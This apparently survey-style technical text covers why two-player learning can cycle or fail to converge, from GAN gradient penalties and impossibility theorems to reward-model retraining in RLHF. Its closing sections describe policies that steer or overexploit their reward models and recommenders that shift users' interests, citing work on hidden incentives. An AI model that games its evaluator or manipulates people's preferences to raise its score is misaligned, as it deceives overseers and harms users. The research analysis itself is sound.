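For a discriminator, the usual version is a zero-centred gradient penalty, which penalises the squared slope of its score with respect to its input. In the Dirac-GAN this penalty is ½γψ². Mescheder and colleagues prove that it makes training converge from starting points near the equilibrium, and that the rotation disappears at γ = 1 with the standard loss. The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks at a rate of about 0.5 per unit of training time. At γ = 2 the rate falls to 0.13, because the penalty restrains the discriminator too much.

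The penalty must also be zero at the solution. One popular penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1, so the discriminator still pushes the generator when the generator is already perfect. Mescheder and colleagues found that training with this penalty does not converge in the Dirac-GAN. In other games, a penalty can make training converge to the wrong point. The game f = x(y − 1) has its solution at (0, 1), but with a follower penalty of ½γy², both players' gradients are zero at (γ, 1). The players stop circling, but the leader settles at x = γ instead of x = 0.

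Convergence from nearby starting points may not be enough in practice. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained image generators on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. With a penalty on real images alone, which in theory is sufficient near the equilibrium, training diverged early and the discriminator's slope on generated images exploded. With penalties on both real and generated images, training was stable, but the generator still produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds under the standard loss. It produced all 1,000 under a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one.

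### Correcting the gradients

Some remedies change the updates rather than the losses. Balduzzi and colleagues multiply the players' gradients by Aᵀ and add the result to the original gradients. On f = xy, this adds a pull straight towards the centre. It requires two products of a vector with a matrix of second derivatives, each taking about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The correction can also pull players into an unstable equilibrium that they would otherwise leave, so the algorithm has to check which sign to give it.

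Balduzzi and colleagues tested the correction on a GAN whose real data form 16 clusters in a grid. With simultaneous gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later jumped from one to another, which they compare to the cycles in small games. With the correction, the generator learned the whole grid.

A leader that uses the hypergradient can also stop the rotation. In the penalised game, the hypergradient formula replaces the leader's slope, y, with x/γ. The leader's update then no longer depends on the follower's current position, which removes the feedback that causes the rotation. Without the penalty, the formula fails because it needs the inverse of the follower's curvature, which is zero.

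Fiez and colleagues report that the leader–follower update removed rotation in GAN training and often reached good solutions at learning rates that made simultaneous updates cycle. They damped the update heavily, which makes it harder to tell how it worked. On f = xy, damping of 10,000 would leave a pull toward the equilibrium of only 0.0001x, so the correction probably acted mainly where the two networks affect each other strongly.

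### Which remedies survive noise

Training on small batches of data adds random error to every gradient, which keeps plain extragradient from converging even on f = xy. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) adds noise of variance σ² to the leader's gradient. Each update then multiplies the average squared distance from the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴ and adds (1 + η²)η²σ². The pull toward the solution and the noise both scale with η², so smaller steps weaken them equally. With η = 0.1, the average squared distance levels off at 1.02σ², and with tiny steps it would level off at σ². The paper proves that no schedule of step sizes brings this distance to zero, however small the noise.

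Making the trial step larger than the real step repairs the method. The pull toward the solution then depends on the product of the two step sizes, while the noise depends mainly on the square of the real step. With a trial step of 0.1 and a real step of 0.01, the average squared distance from the solution levels off at about 0.05σ², but the players approach the solution about five times more slowly. If both step sizes shrink at suitable rates, the last iterate converges. Larger batches also help, but each update then takes more computation.

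Optimistic steps are as vulnerable to noise as extragradient, while the other remedies are less affected by it. Gidel and colleagues show that when the losses are convex and the choices are bounded, noise adds an error proportional to η to the averaged iterates, so smaller steps reduce it. Smaller steps also reduce the effect of noise when a penalty is used, because the penalty's pull scales with η while the noise scales with η². With γ = 1 and small steps, the average squared distance from the equilibrium on f = xy levels off at roughly 1.5ησ². A hypergradient leader can converge despite noise if the learning rates shrink suitably, but it needs second derivatives, which are also noisy.

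### Evidence from language models

Few studies have directly measured circling in language-model training. The recent results above concern small games and image generators. Experiments on preference games, such as those by Pásztor and colleagues, usually measure how often the trained policy beats a fixed model.

Failure to converge is hard to detect, partly because a game has no single loss that should fall throughout training. Mescheder and colleagues checked convergence on two-dimensional data because they knew of no measure that would reliably detect non-convergence in high dimensions. A language model's equilibrium is also unknown, so nobody can plot the distance to it.

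Comparing saved policies with one another would be more informative than comparing each with a fixed model. In the three-answer example, suppose a policy mostly gives answer C early in training, then B, then A. Each version beats the one before it, so training appears to make steady progress, even though the first version beats the last.

Many preference methods also penalise policies for moving away from a reference model. This penalty should reduce circling in the same way as the follower's penalty on f = xy, but it can also move the end point. A run that settles under a strong penalty therefore doesn't show that the preference game would settle without it.

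## Can any algorithm guarantee that both learners settle?

No algorithm can guarantee that both learners settle under every pair of well-behaved losses, although gradient descent can guarantee convergence for a single well-behaved loss. Letcher (2020) proved the impossibility in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* by constructing a game in which every possible outcome of training is unsatisfactory.

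### What gradient descent guarantees for one loss

On a smooth loss, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to a stationary point from any starting point if two conditions hold. The first is that the loss is coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the parameters go to infinity in any direction. The second is that either its stationary points are isolated or a power series describes the loss near every point.

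As in the standard hypergradient theorem, the proof shows that small enough steps keep lowering the loss. A coercive loss has a minimum, so it cannot fall without limit, and the gradient must shrink to zero. Descent may still stop at a point that is not the minimum.

With two learners, this argument fails at the first step. Each learner's update can raise the other's loss, so neither loss has to keep falling.

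### A game with nowhere good to settle

Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two conditions:

- **It stops only at stationary points.** Each player's loss must have zero slope in that player's own parameters. Otherwise, some player could still improve.
- **It avoids strict maxima.** For any strict maximum and any bounded region of starting points, some choice of settings, such as the learning rate, must make the starting points that lead to the maximum a set of zero volume.

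At a strict maximum, both slopes are zero and the symmetric part of the game's matrix of second derivatives is negative definite. Any small change a player makes to its own parameters would then lower its loss.

The game has one parameter per player, and its losses are:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]

The terms that combine x and y have opposite signs in the two losses, so the interaction between the players is zero-sum. Both losses are coercive and analytic, and gradient descent on either one alone, adjusting both parameters, would converge. But the two losses have their minima in different places. Both players' slopes are zero only at (0, 0), which is a strict maximum. The −x²/2 and −y²/2 terms push the players away from that point, the highest powers stop them from escaping to infinity, and the xy terms prevent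 both slopes from being zero anywhere else.

Any algorithm must therefore produce one of four outcomes:

1. The parameters grow without limit, and both losses go to infinity.
2. The players converge to (0, 0), which breaks the second condition.
3. The players converge to a point where at least one slope is not zero, which breaks the first condition.
4. The parameters stay bounded but never converge.

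On this game, a reasonable algorithm must either diverge or cycle. The theorem covers every rule that computes the next parameters from earlier ones, including rules with memory or randomness. Letcher also ran existing algorithms, including ones with alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps, on the game 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.01, and every run cycled.

A simpler zero-sum game from the same paper shows how the players get trapped. The leader lowers and the follower raises

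f = xy − ½x² + ¼x⁴ + ½y² − ¼y⁴.

Each player would settle at 1 or −1 if the xy term were removed. With that term, the only stationary point is again (0, 0), a strict maximum for both players' losses. Under tiny gradient steps, half the squared distance from (0, 0) changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This rate is positive when the distance is between 0 and 1 and negative when it is above √2, so the players are drawn into the ring between distances 1 and √2. The ring contains no stationary point, and they circle there indefinitely. Letcher proved that the existing algorithms fail to converge in this game from almost every starting point if their learning rates are small enough.

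It follows that neither game has a measure of progress for a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded, meaning a continuous quantity with a lower limit that falls at every update until training stops. Developers therefore can't expect to find a general substitute for the falling loss curve of ordinary training.

### A minimum that training almost never finds

Letcher's second theorem shows that the trouble can occur even in a game with a good stationary point. The proof changes the first game inside a small circle around (0, 0) so that this point becomes a strict minimum. It is still the only stationary point, and it attracts players who start close enough to it.

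The game is unchanged outside the circle, so an algorithm takes the same steps as before until it enters. A reasonable algorithm almost never converges to (0, 0) in the original game, so if the circle is small enough, very few starting points lead into it. For any reasonable algorithm and any bounded distribution of starting points, Letcher can choose a circle that makes the probability of cycling or diverging as close to 1 as desired. In the experiments, the circle had a radius of 0.01 and the starting points came from a standard normal distribution, which puts about one start in 20,000 inside the circle.

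### Why different algorithms end in the same cycle

Many algorithms behave alike once their steps are small. In *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, Hsieh and colleagues write each update as a gradient step plus an error. For extragradient, the error is the difference between the gradients at the trial point and the current point, and it shrinks in proportion to the step size. If the step sizes fall towards zero at a suitable rate, the algorithm eventually tracks the flow, the path the players would follow with infinitely small gradient steps. The same is true of simultaneous, alternating and optimistic steps, and of methods that estimate gradients from loss values.

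All these algorithms converge, with probability 1, to an internally chain-transitive set of the flow. This is a closed, bounded set in which we can get from any point to any other by following the flow and making occasional jumps, however small we require the jumps to be. Stationary points and cycles are both examples. With a single loss, such a set contains only stationary points, because the flow runs downhill and tiny jumps can't bring it back up. With two losses, the set can be an attracting cycle that contains no stationary point. If training starts near such a cycle, we can make the probability that it converges to the cycle as close to 1 as we like by using small enough steps.

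One of their examples adds a small term to the bilinear game:

f = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴),

where ε is a small positive number. Under the flow, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x + ε(y − y³), so half the squared distance from (0, 0) changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). Because ε is small, each lap is nearly a circle of some radius r. Over one lap, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the average rate is

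ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8).

This is zero at r² = 4/3, or r ≈ 1.15. The players spiral towards the circle of that radius from both inside and outside, and the only stationary point, (0, 0), repels them.

Extragradient converges on the plain bilinear game because its trial step adds an inward pull. With step size η, the pull reduces half the squared distance at a rate of about ½ηr². On f = xy nothing opposes this pull, so even a tiny one is enough. Here it has to overcome an outward push of ½εr² near the centre. Balancing the two moves the cycle to

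r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε).

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the cycle's radius falls only from 1.15 to 1.10. If the step size shrinks over time, as the theorem assumes, the inward pull fades and the cycle returns to its full size. A step size larger than ε would bring extragradient to (0, 0), but that is a bad place to stop because any small move by the follower would leave it better off. In the experiments, the optimiser Adam also converged to (0, 0).

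A second example does have a good solution, near (0.08, 0.4), which attracts players who start very close to it. But an unstable cycle surrounds the solution, and players outside that cycle move towards a larger, attracting one. Gradient noise can also carry players out past the inner cycle. Averaging the path doesn't help, because the average can converge to a point that isn't stationary.

### How long the search can take

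A solution can also exist but take too long to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study zero-sum games in which the players choose from a bounded set. The goal is to find a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is small enough relative to ε and the curvature of the objective.

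The restriction to small moves matters because an equilibrium may not exist without it. Suppose the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the leader tries to lower (x − y)² while the follower tries to raise it. The leader can improve whenever the numbers differ, and the follower can improve whenever they match, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium. When larger moves are allowed, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general.

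For small moves, finding the point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. In the standard example, we start at one end of a path in an enormous network and must find any other path end. Following our own path to its other end works, but the path may be exponentially long. Most experts doubt that a fast general method exists.

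Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries if it can learn about f only by querying its value and slope at chosen points. This holds even when the required accuracy and the smoothness of f are moderate. By contrast, a single loss with curvature of at most L needs a number of queries proportional to L/ε, however many parameters it has.

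Their proof relies on constraints that tie the players' choices together, which solver–evaluator training doesn't usually have. Such constraints can themselves make the problem hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem can be PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective if the two players face different constraints. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard without such coupling, when each parameter has its own range from 0 to 1.

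Bernasconi and Castiglioni attribute the difference from ordinary training to the lack of a measure of progress. Like gradient descent, gradient descent–ascent searches for a point where its updates stop, but it has no falling quantity like the loss to guide the search. These are worst-case theorems, like the bilevel hardness results.

### When the equilibria form a loop

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) ask whether any rule could lead players to Nash equilibria in every finite game. The rule must move the players continuously and leave them in place at every Nash equilibrium. There must also be a continuous quantity that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant across each connected group of equilibria.

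In one game with three actions per player, no rule can guarantee that both learners settle at a Nash equilibrium. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no holes. A successful rule would have to shrink the whole space into a thin band around the loop while holding the loop still. This is impossible for the same reason that we can't shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

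The game depends on exact coincidences among its payoffs. In almost all games, which lack such coincidences, a rule can meet every requirement by choosing one equilibrium and moving the players straight towards it, but it must compute that equilibrium first. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that heavy computation is unavoidable, and that no rule with quickly computable steps converges in every game unless PPAD problems are easy. They proved versions of this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. Players who jump to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long.

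Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) bring the argument closer to gradient training in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*. Their game is zero-sum with a quadratic objective, and each player has three parameters between 0 and 1. The points where neither player can improve by following its gradient form a loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic algorithm can both stay put at all these points and converge stably to the set from every starting point. The result covers gradient descent–ascent, extragradient, optimistic steps and momentum, even with changing step sizes. A version for approximate equilibria also holds for all games close enough to this one, so the result doesn't depend on the game's exact coefficients.

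This impossibility result is weaker than Letcher's. It rules out stable convergence to the whole set of equilibria, but it doesn't show that any particular run will cycle. Soleymani and colleagues note that an algorithm can avoid this limitation by using randomness or by targeting one selected equilibrium.

### Structure that brings the guarantee back

Nobody has shown whether such cycles arise in large practical systems. Letcher calls this an open question for generative adversarial networks and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and Hsieh and colleagues say the same of their own examples. The impossibility theorems apply to broad classes of games, but an extra assumption can exclude the bad cases.

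The two-sided PL condition requires f to satisfy the PL condition in x for every fixed y, and −f to satisfy it in y for every fixed x. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) credits Yang and colleagues with proving that alternating gradient steps then converge to the only equilibrium, with the error shrinking by a fixed factor per step. The condition excludes the cycling examples. The PL condition allows a zero slope only at a global minimum, but in Letcher's zero-sum game, for example, when y = 0 the leader's slope is zero at x = 0, which is a local maximum.

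A policy and a reward model are usually not opponents, so they need a general-sum version. Chao and Etesami require each player's own loss to satisfy the PL condition in its own parameters. Every stationary point is then a Nash equilibrium, but there may be several, and ordinary gradient steps may not reach any of them. Take the losses

½x² + 2xy and ½y² + 2xy.

Each player's loss is strongly convex in that player's own parameter, and the only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). But players who start at (1, −1) move apart forever, because the leader keeps raising x and the follower keeps lowering y. Chao and Etesami therefore propose modified algorithms and further conditions for such cases.

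In a potential game, both players' gradients come from a single function. Small gradient steps lower that function, and the guarantee for minimizing a single loss applies if that function is coercive. In the diverging example, the function is ½x² + ½y² + 2xy, which isn't coercive because it falls without limit along the line y = −x. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) also lists potential games among those in which players settle if they repeatedly switch to their best responses. Bi-NAC is a potential game because its actor and critic share one objective, but a policy and a reward model with different objectives generally don't form a potential game.

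Some games have hidden convexity, which means that f is convex–concave in the players' outputs but not in their parameters. Suppose each player is a single neuron, with outputs u = tanh x and v = tanh y, and f = ½u² + uv − ½v². Then f is not convex in x, because tanh flattens out. Even so, under tiny gradient steps the quantity ½(sinh² x + sinh² y) falls at the rate u² + v², so the players must settle at (0, 0). The calculation works because each output has its own parameter. In a language model, many outputs share the same parameters, so this argument doesn't apply.

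### What changes when the leader anticipates

A leader that uses the hypergradient is not reasonable in Letcher's sense. In the running example, it stops at the Stackelberg equilibrium, (1, 1), where its myopic gradient, x − 2, is −1. Stopping there breaks the first condition, even though the equilibrium is the point the leader is meant to find. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out leader–follower training, although the theorem's third outcome would have to count as a success.

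Anticipating only the other player's next gradient step doesn't guarantee that both learners settle. Letcher's list of cycling algorithms includes Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each player accounts for how its choice will affect the other's next update. LOLA's correction for this effect is proportional to the learning rate, so it fades as the steps get smaller, and LOLA still cycles. The hypergradient accounts for the follower's full response, which doesn't depend on the learning rate.

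If the follower has a single best response that varies smoothly with the leader's choice, the leader has an ordinary loss to minimise, the hyper-objective F, and its value again measures progress. If F is also coercive and meets the other conditions for convergence on a single loss, gradient descent on F converges. The follower then settles too, because its best response stops changing.

Letcher's zero-sum game shows that the learners can cycle when the follower has no single best response. At x = 0, y = 1 and y = −1 give the follower the same payoff. Suppose a very fast follower starts near 1 and climbs by gradient steps. The leader lowers x until it reaches about −0.38, where the follower's nearby maximum disappears and y drops from about 0.58 to −1.15. The leader then raises x until the reverse happens at 0.38, and the cycle repeats. The reaction term can't prevent this, because in a zero-sum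 game it is zero once the follower has responded.

A follower that always found its global best response would not settle either. The leader's best choice is x = 0, where the follower is indifferent. The leader would approach 0 with shrinking steps, but the follower would jump between values near 1 and −1 each time x changed sign. If the follower were a reward model, the policy would be almost constant while the scores it trained on kept changing.

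## What happens when the evaluator is retrained on the solver's own outputs?

Retraining keeps an evaluator accurate on the solver's current outputs. This may not be enough to guide the solver well, because the solver learns by moving towards slightly different outputs, and an evaluator can score the current output exactly right while being wrong about which changes would improve it.

In iterative RLHF, the evaluator is a reward model trained on comparisons of outputs from the solver, called the policy. The policy trains to raise the score the reward model gives its outputs, and its new outputs supply the next round of comparisons. Each policy update therefore changes the data that the next reward model learns from, but ordinary policy training does not account for this effect.

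### A solver that overshoots

Suppose the solver's output is a single number y, such as the length of an answer, and its true utility is U(y) = 4y − y². The best output is y = 2, where U = 4. The evaluator can only represent a straight line through zero, r(y) = φy. After every solver update, it refits the slope φ so that r(y) equals U(y) at the current output, which gives φ = 4 − y. The solver maximises φy − 0.1y², where the second term stands in for the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

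A myopic solver treats φ as fixed, so it stops where φ − 0.2y = 0. Combined with φ = 4 − y, this gives y ≈ 3.33. The true utility and the evaluator's score are both about 2.22 there, but the evaluator's slope is +0.67 while the true utility's slope is −2.67. The evaluator therefore scores longer answers higher although they are worse, and only the effort cost keeps the solver from making them even longer.

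A solver that anticipates refitting substitutes φ = 4 − y into its score, which then equals U(y). It therefore maximises 4y − 1.1y² and settles at y ≈ 1.82, where U ≈ 3.97. The evaluator again scores the current output exactly. Its slope has the right sign but is too steep, at 2.18 compared with the true slope of 0.36.

Even the myopic solver does far better with retraining than without it. If we fitted the evaluator once, at y = 1, and then froze it, its slope would stay at 3 and the solver would go to y = 15, where U = −165.

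The anticipating solver always does at least as well on true utility minus effort, but it can do worse on true utility alone. With an effort cost of 0.5y², the myopic solver stops at the peak of U, y = 2, while the anticipating solver stops at 1.33, where U is 3.56. Once the cost exceeds about 0.31y², the myopic solver ends with the higher true utility. An effort penalty of the right size can therefore keep the myopic solver from overshooting, but a developer who doesn't know U can't calculate that size.

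### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the data they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, which changes the data again. Whether this settles depends on three numbers:

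- γ is the minimum curvature of the model's loss, which must be positive (strong convexity).
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, full retraining converges to a single point from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every part of this condition is necessary. Retraining never converges on some problems when ε ≥ γ/β, or when strong convexity is missing, however weakly the data react.

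In the worked example, the solver corresponds to the model being retrained, and the evaluator's slope φ corresponds to the data that change in response. The solver's loss is 0.1y² − φy, so γ = 0.2 and β = 1. The slope changes by 1 when y changes by 1, so ε = 1, which is five times the limit of γ/β = 0.2. If the solver fully re-optimises in every round, its next output is 5(4 − y) = 20 − 5y, so any deviation from the fixed point of 3.33 grows fivefold and changes sign each round. Starting from 3.3, the outputs are 3.5, 2.5, 7.5 and then −17.5.

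If the solver takes small gradient steps and the evaluator refits after each one, the solver moves at speed 4 − 1.2y and converges to 3.33 from any starting point. The corresponding theorem for gradient steps doesn't cover this case, because it requires ε to be below about 0.17. That bound has to hold whether the evaluator's reaction pulls the solver back or pushes it further away. Here it pulls the solver back, because a larger y lowers the evaluator's slope. If a larger y raised the slope, with φ = 4 + y, the solver would diverge even with tiny steps.

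### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. In the example, y = 3.33 is stable and y = 1.82 is optimal.

The distinction matches the one between Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. At 3.33, neither the solver nor the evaluator gains by changing alone. In strategic classification, Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative optimum is the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, makes the same connection and stresses that an optimal point may not be stable. For instance, at y = 1.82, a solver that took the evaluator's slope as fixed would move to 10.9.

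When the data react weakly, the two kinds of point are close together. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ. In the example, with outputs limited to between 0 and 4, this bound is 40 but the actual distance is 1.5, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice, even when retraining reliably converges to it. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. For example, suppose effort costs ½y² and the evaluator refits its slope to φ = 0.8y. A solver that re-optimises against a fixed slope chooses y = φ, so each round multiplies y by 0.8 and the solver converges to 0. But once the evaluator has refitted, the solver's score minus effort is 0.8y² − 0.5y² = 0.3y², which is lowest at y = 0.

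### How one output moves the reward model

Gauthier and colleagues work out what a policy would maximise if it took the retraining of its reward model into account. With the policy as leader, the usual hypergradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus a reaction term, which they call "parameter-steering".

They then rewrite the steering term with influence functions. Suppose training gave slightly more weight to one output o. If ℓ(o, φ) is the reward model's loss on that output and H is the Hessian of its whole training loss, the best-fitting parameters φ* would move in the direction

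I(o) = −H⁻¹ ∇φ ℓ(o, φ*).

When the policy makes an output more likely, that output gets more weight in the next training set. The reward model's total reaction is therefore an average over the policy's outputs:

dφ*/dθ = average of I(o) (∇θ log π(o))ᵀ.

The ordinary policy gradient is also an average, of each output's reward times ∇θ log π(o). The two terms therefore combine into an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward,

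r̃(o) = r(o) + ḡ · I(o),

where ḡ is the average gradient of the policy's scores with respect to φ. The added term estimates how much training on o would raise the policy's average score.

We can check this on the worked example. Suppose the solver's outputs are tightly clustered around 3.33 and the evaluator minimises its squared error. The evaluator gives an output of 3.5 a score of 2.33, but the true utility is 1.75. Training on that output would lower the evaluator's slope, so the added term is −0.61 and the effective reward is 1.72. An output of 3.2 gets a score of 2.13, and its true utility is 2.56. Training on it would raise the evaluator's slope, so the effective reward is 2.13 + 0.41 = 2.54. The added term therefore reverses the evaluator's ranking, giving the shorter output the higher reward. At 3.33, the slope of the effective reward is −2.67, the same as that of the true utility.

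Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of the myopic policy "alignment collapse". The policy can't separate true quality from the reward model's errors, so it moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other outputs that the reward model does not yet score accurately. For an idealised linear reward model, they prove that the policy's output stays on the line set by the reward model's initial weights and ends up beyond the best point on that line. The proof requires a small enough learning rate and a suitable starting point.

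According to Gauthier and colleagues, the nested-gradient method of STA-RLHF doesn't derive the steering term, so it doesn't show which outputs that term favours.

### Foresighted policy optimisation and its shortcuts

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. The exact term needs an inverse Hessian, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it in three ways. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, use the current reward model instead of the fully refitted one, and count only the effect of training on an output on that output's own score. For a reward model with a squared-error loss, the correction becomes

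−(r(o) − U(o)) ‖∇φ r(o)‖².

This "relaxed" correction lowers the reward of outputs that the reward model overrates and raises the reward of outputs that it underrates. In the worked example it is −(φy − U(y))y². The solver then settles at a point that depends on the correction's weight:

| Weight on the correction | Output y | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.90 |
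| 0.3 | 1.82 | 3.97 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 3.56 |

The simplified correction works well across a wide range of weights, but it uses the true utility U. A developer who could measure U for every output wouldn't need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a "lookahead" correction that compares two successive reward models:

r_t(o) − r_{t−1}(o).

If the reward model overrates an output, training the model on that output should lower the output's score, so a falling score is a sign of overrating. For a reward model that learns from comparisons, the method instead uses the change in the gap between two outputs' scores.

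Once the loop settles, successive evaluators are identical, so the lookahead correction is zero for every output. The myopic end point, y = 3.33 in the worked example, therefore remains a resting point whatever the correction's weight. Lookahead can slow the solver's drift and change its path, but it can't create a new end point. The relaxed correction can, because it compares the scores with U instead of with earlier scores.

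### What a larger evaluator changes

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in a simulation where the output is a list of ten numbers and the true utility has a single sharp peak. The reward model, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on a buffer of 50 recent outputs, with five new ones added in each of 4,000 rounds. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With the relaxed correction, it converged close to the peak, and the result held across five random seeds.

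Standard training without FPO also largely avoided the collapse when the reward model had 256 units in each hidden layer. The policy also approached the peak without FPO when the reward model's training data included every past output, although enlarging the buffer from 1 to 500 outputs did not reliably help.

If the evaluator in the worked example could fit a curve, φ₁y + φ₂y², two different outputs would be enough to recover U exactly, and the myopic solver would settle at 1.82. Keeping old data would not by itself correct the straight-line evaluator, because no straight line matches U. The longer the solver stayed at one output, the more that output would dominate the data. The example suggests that the steering term matters most when the evaluator is too simple for the task or forgets what it has learned about other outputs.

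The simulation also violates the theory's central assumption, that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues measured the loss's curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature at every one. The relaxed correction still pushed the policy in almost the same direction as the inverse-Hessian correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This supports dropping the Hessian. But where the curvature is negative, the inverse-Hessian formula no longer describes how the reward model will respond, so the agreement doesn't show that either correction predicts the response correctly.

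### The test on a language model

The second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 training steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. FPO added its correction to the scores before the top answer was selected. A frozen copy of the original Llama model replaced human judges and rated an answer more highly when it assigned its words higher probability.

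The trained models then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers, with no labels showing which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
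| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is hard to attribute to foresight alone, because the relaxed correction applies the frozen judge to all eight candidate answers, while standard training uses the judge only to train the reward model on the answer already chosen. A fairer baseline would use the judge to pick the answer directly. The judge is also a copy of the model that the policy started from, so the correction partly rewards answers that would have been natural for the original model. The correction's advantage on TruthfulQA may come from the policy drifting less during training.

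The lookahead result is a cleaner test because that version chooses answers without using the judge. Its advantage is small. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. These tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs, and each version was trained only once, with the same random seed.

There is better evidence that lookahead measures what it should. It correctly estimated whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer for 93% of candidates, and the correction changed the chosen answer in 224 of the 500 steps. All three models scored about the same on general-knowledge tests.

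The language-model test is also more favorable to the theory than real training would be, because it trained only the last layer of the reward model. That layer is linear, so the preference loss is convex in its weights. Developers who retrain the whole reward model lose that convexity.

### When anticipation becomes manipulation

FPO deliberately gives the policy an incentive to account for how its outputs change the reward model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, argue that designers often want to avoid such incentives. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions or drive away the readers who are hard to predict. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, and they warn that a system trained on human feedback could similarly change people's preferences to make them easier to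 satisfy.

The performative optimum can involve this behaviour. In an example based on one by Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the forecast is 0.5 + θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the true chance and has an expected squared error of 0.188. The optimal forecast is 0.83, when the true chance is only 0.77. Its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

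According to Krueger and colleagues, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from the learner if the training method would not lead the learner to that behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. A myopic policy in iterative RLHF has a hidden incentive to steer its reward model, and FPO reveals that incentive.

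Training can also reveal such an incentive by accident. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its current reward by ½ but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that learns only from its current reward should therefore defect, and ordinary training produced agents that did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although each still learned only from its current reward. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also caused faster and larger changes in users' interests.

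RLHF developers can easily create an outer loop of this kind without adding a steering term. If a developer trains several policies, each with its own reward model, and keeps those with the highest final scores, they are selecting partly for policies that have shifted their reward models in a favourable direction.

Whether anticipation corrects or corrupts a policy depends partly on when the evaluator refits. In the worked example, the evaluator refits to the anticipating solver's output before scoring it. The score then equals the true utility, so the solver can raise it only by producing something better. The same is true on average for any evaluator that fits accurate labels by least squares, with a constant term and no regularisation, if it trains on the same outputs that it scores. Its errors on those outputs average zero, so their average score equals their average true utility.

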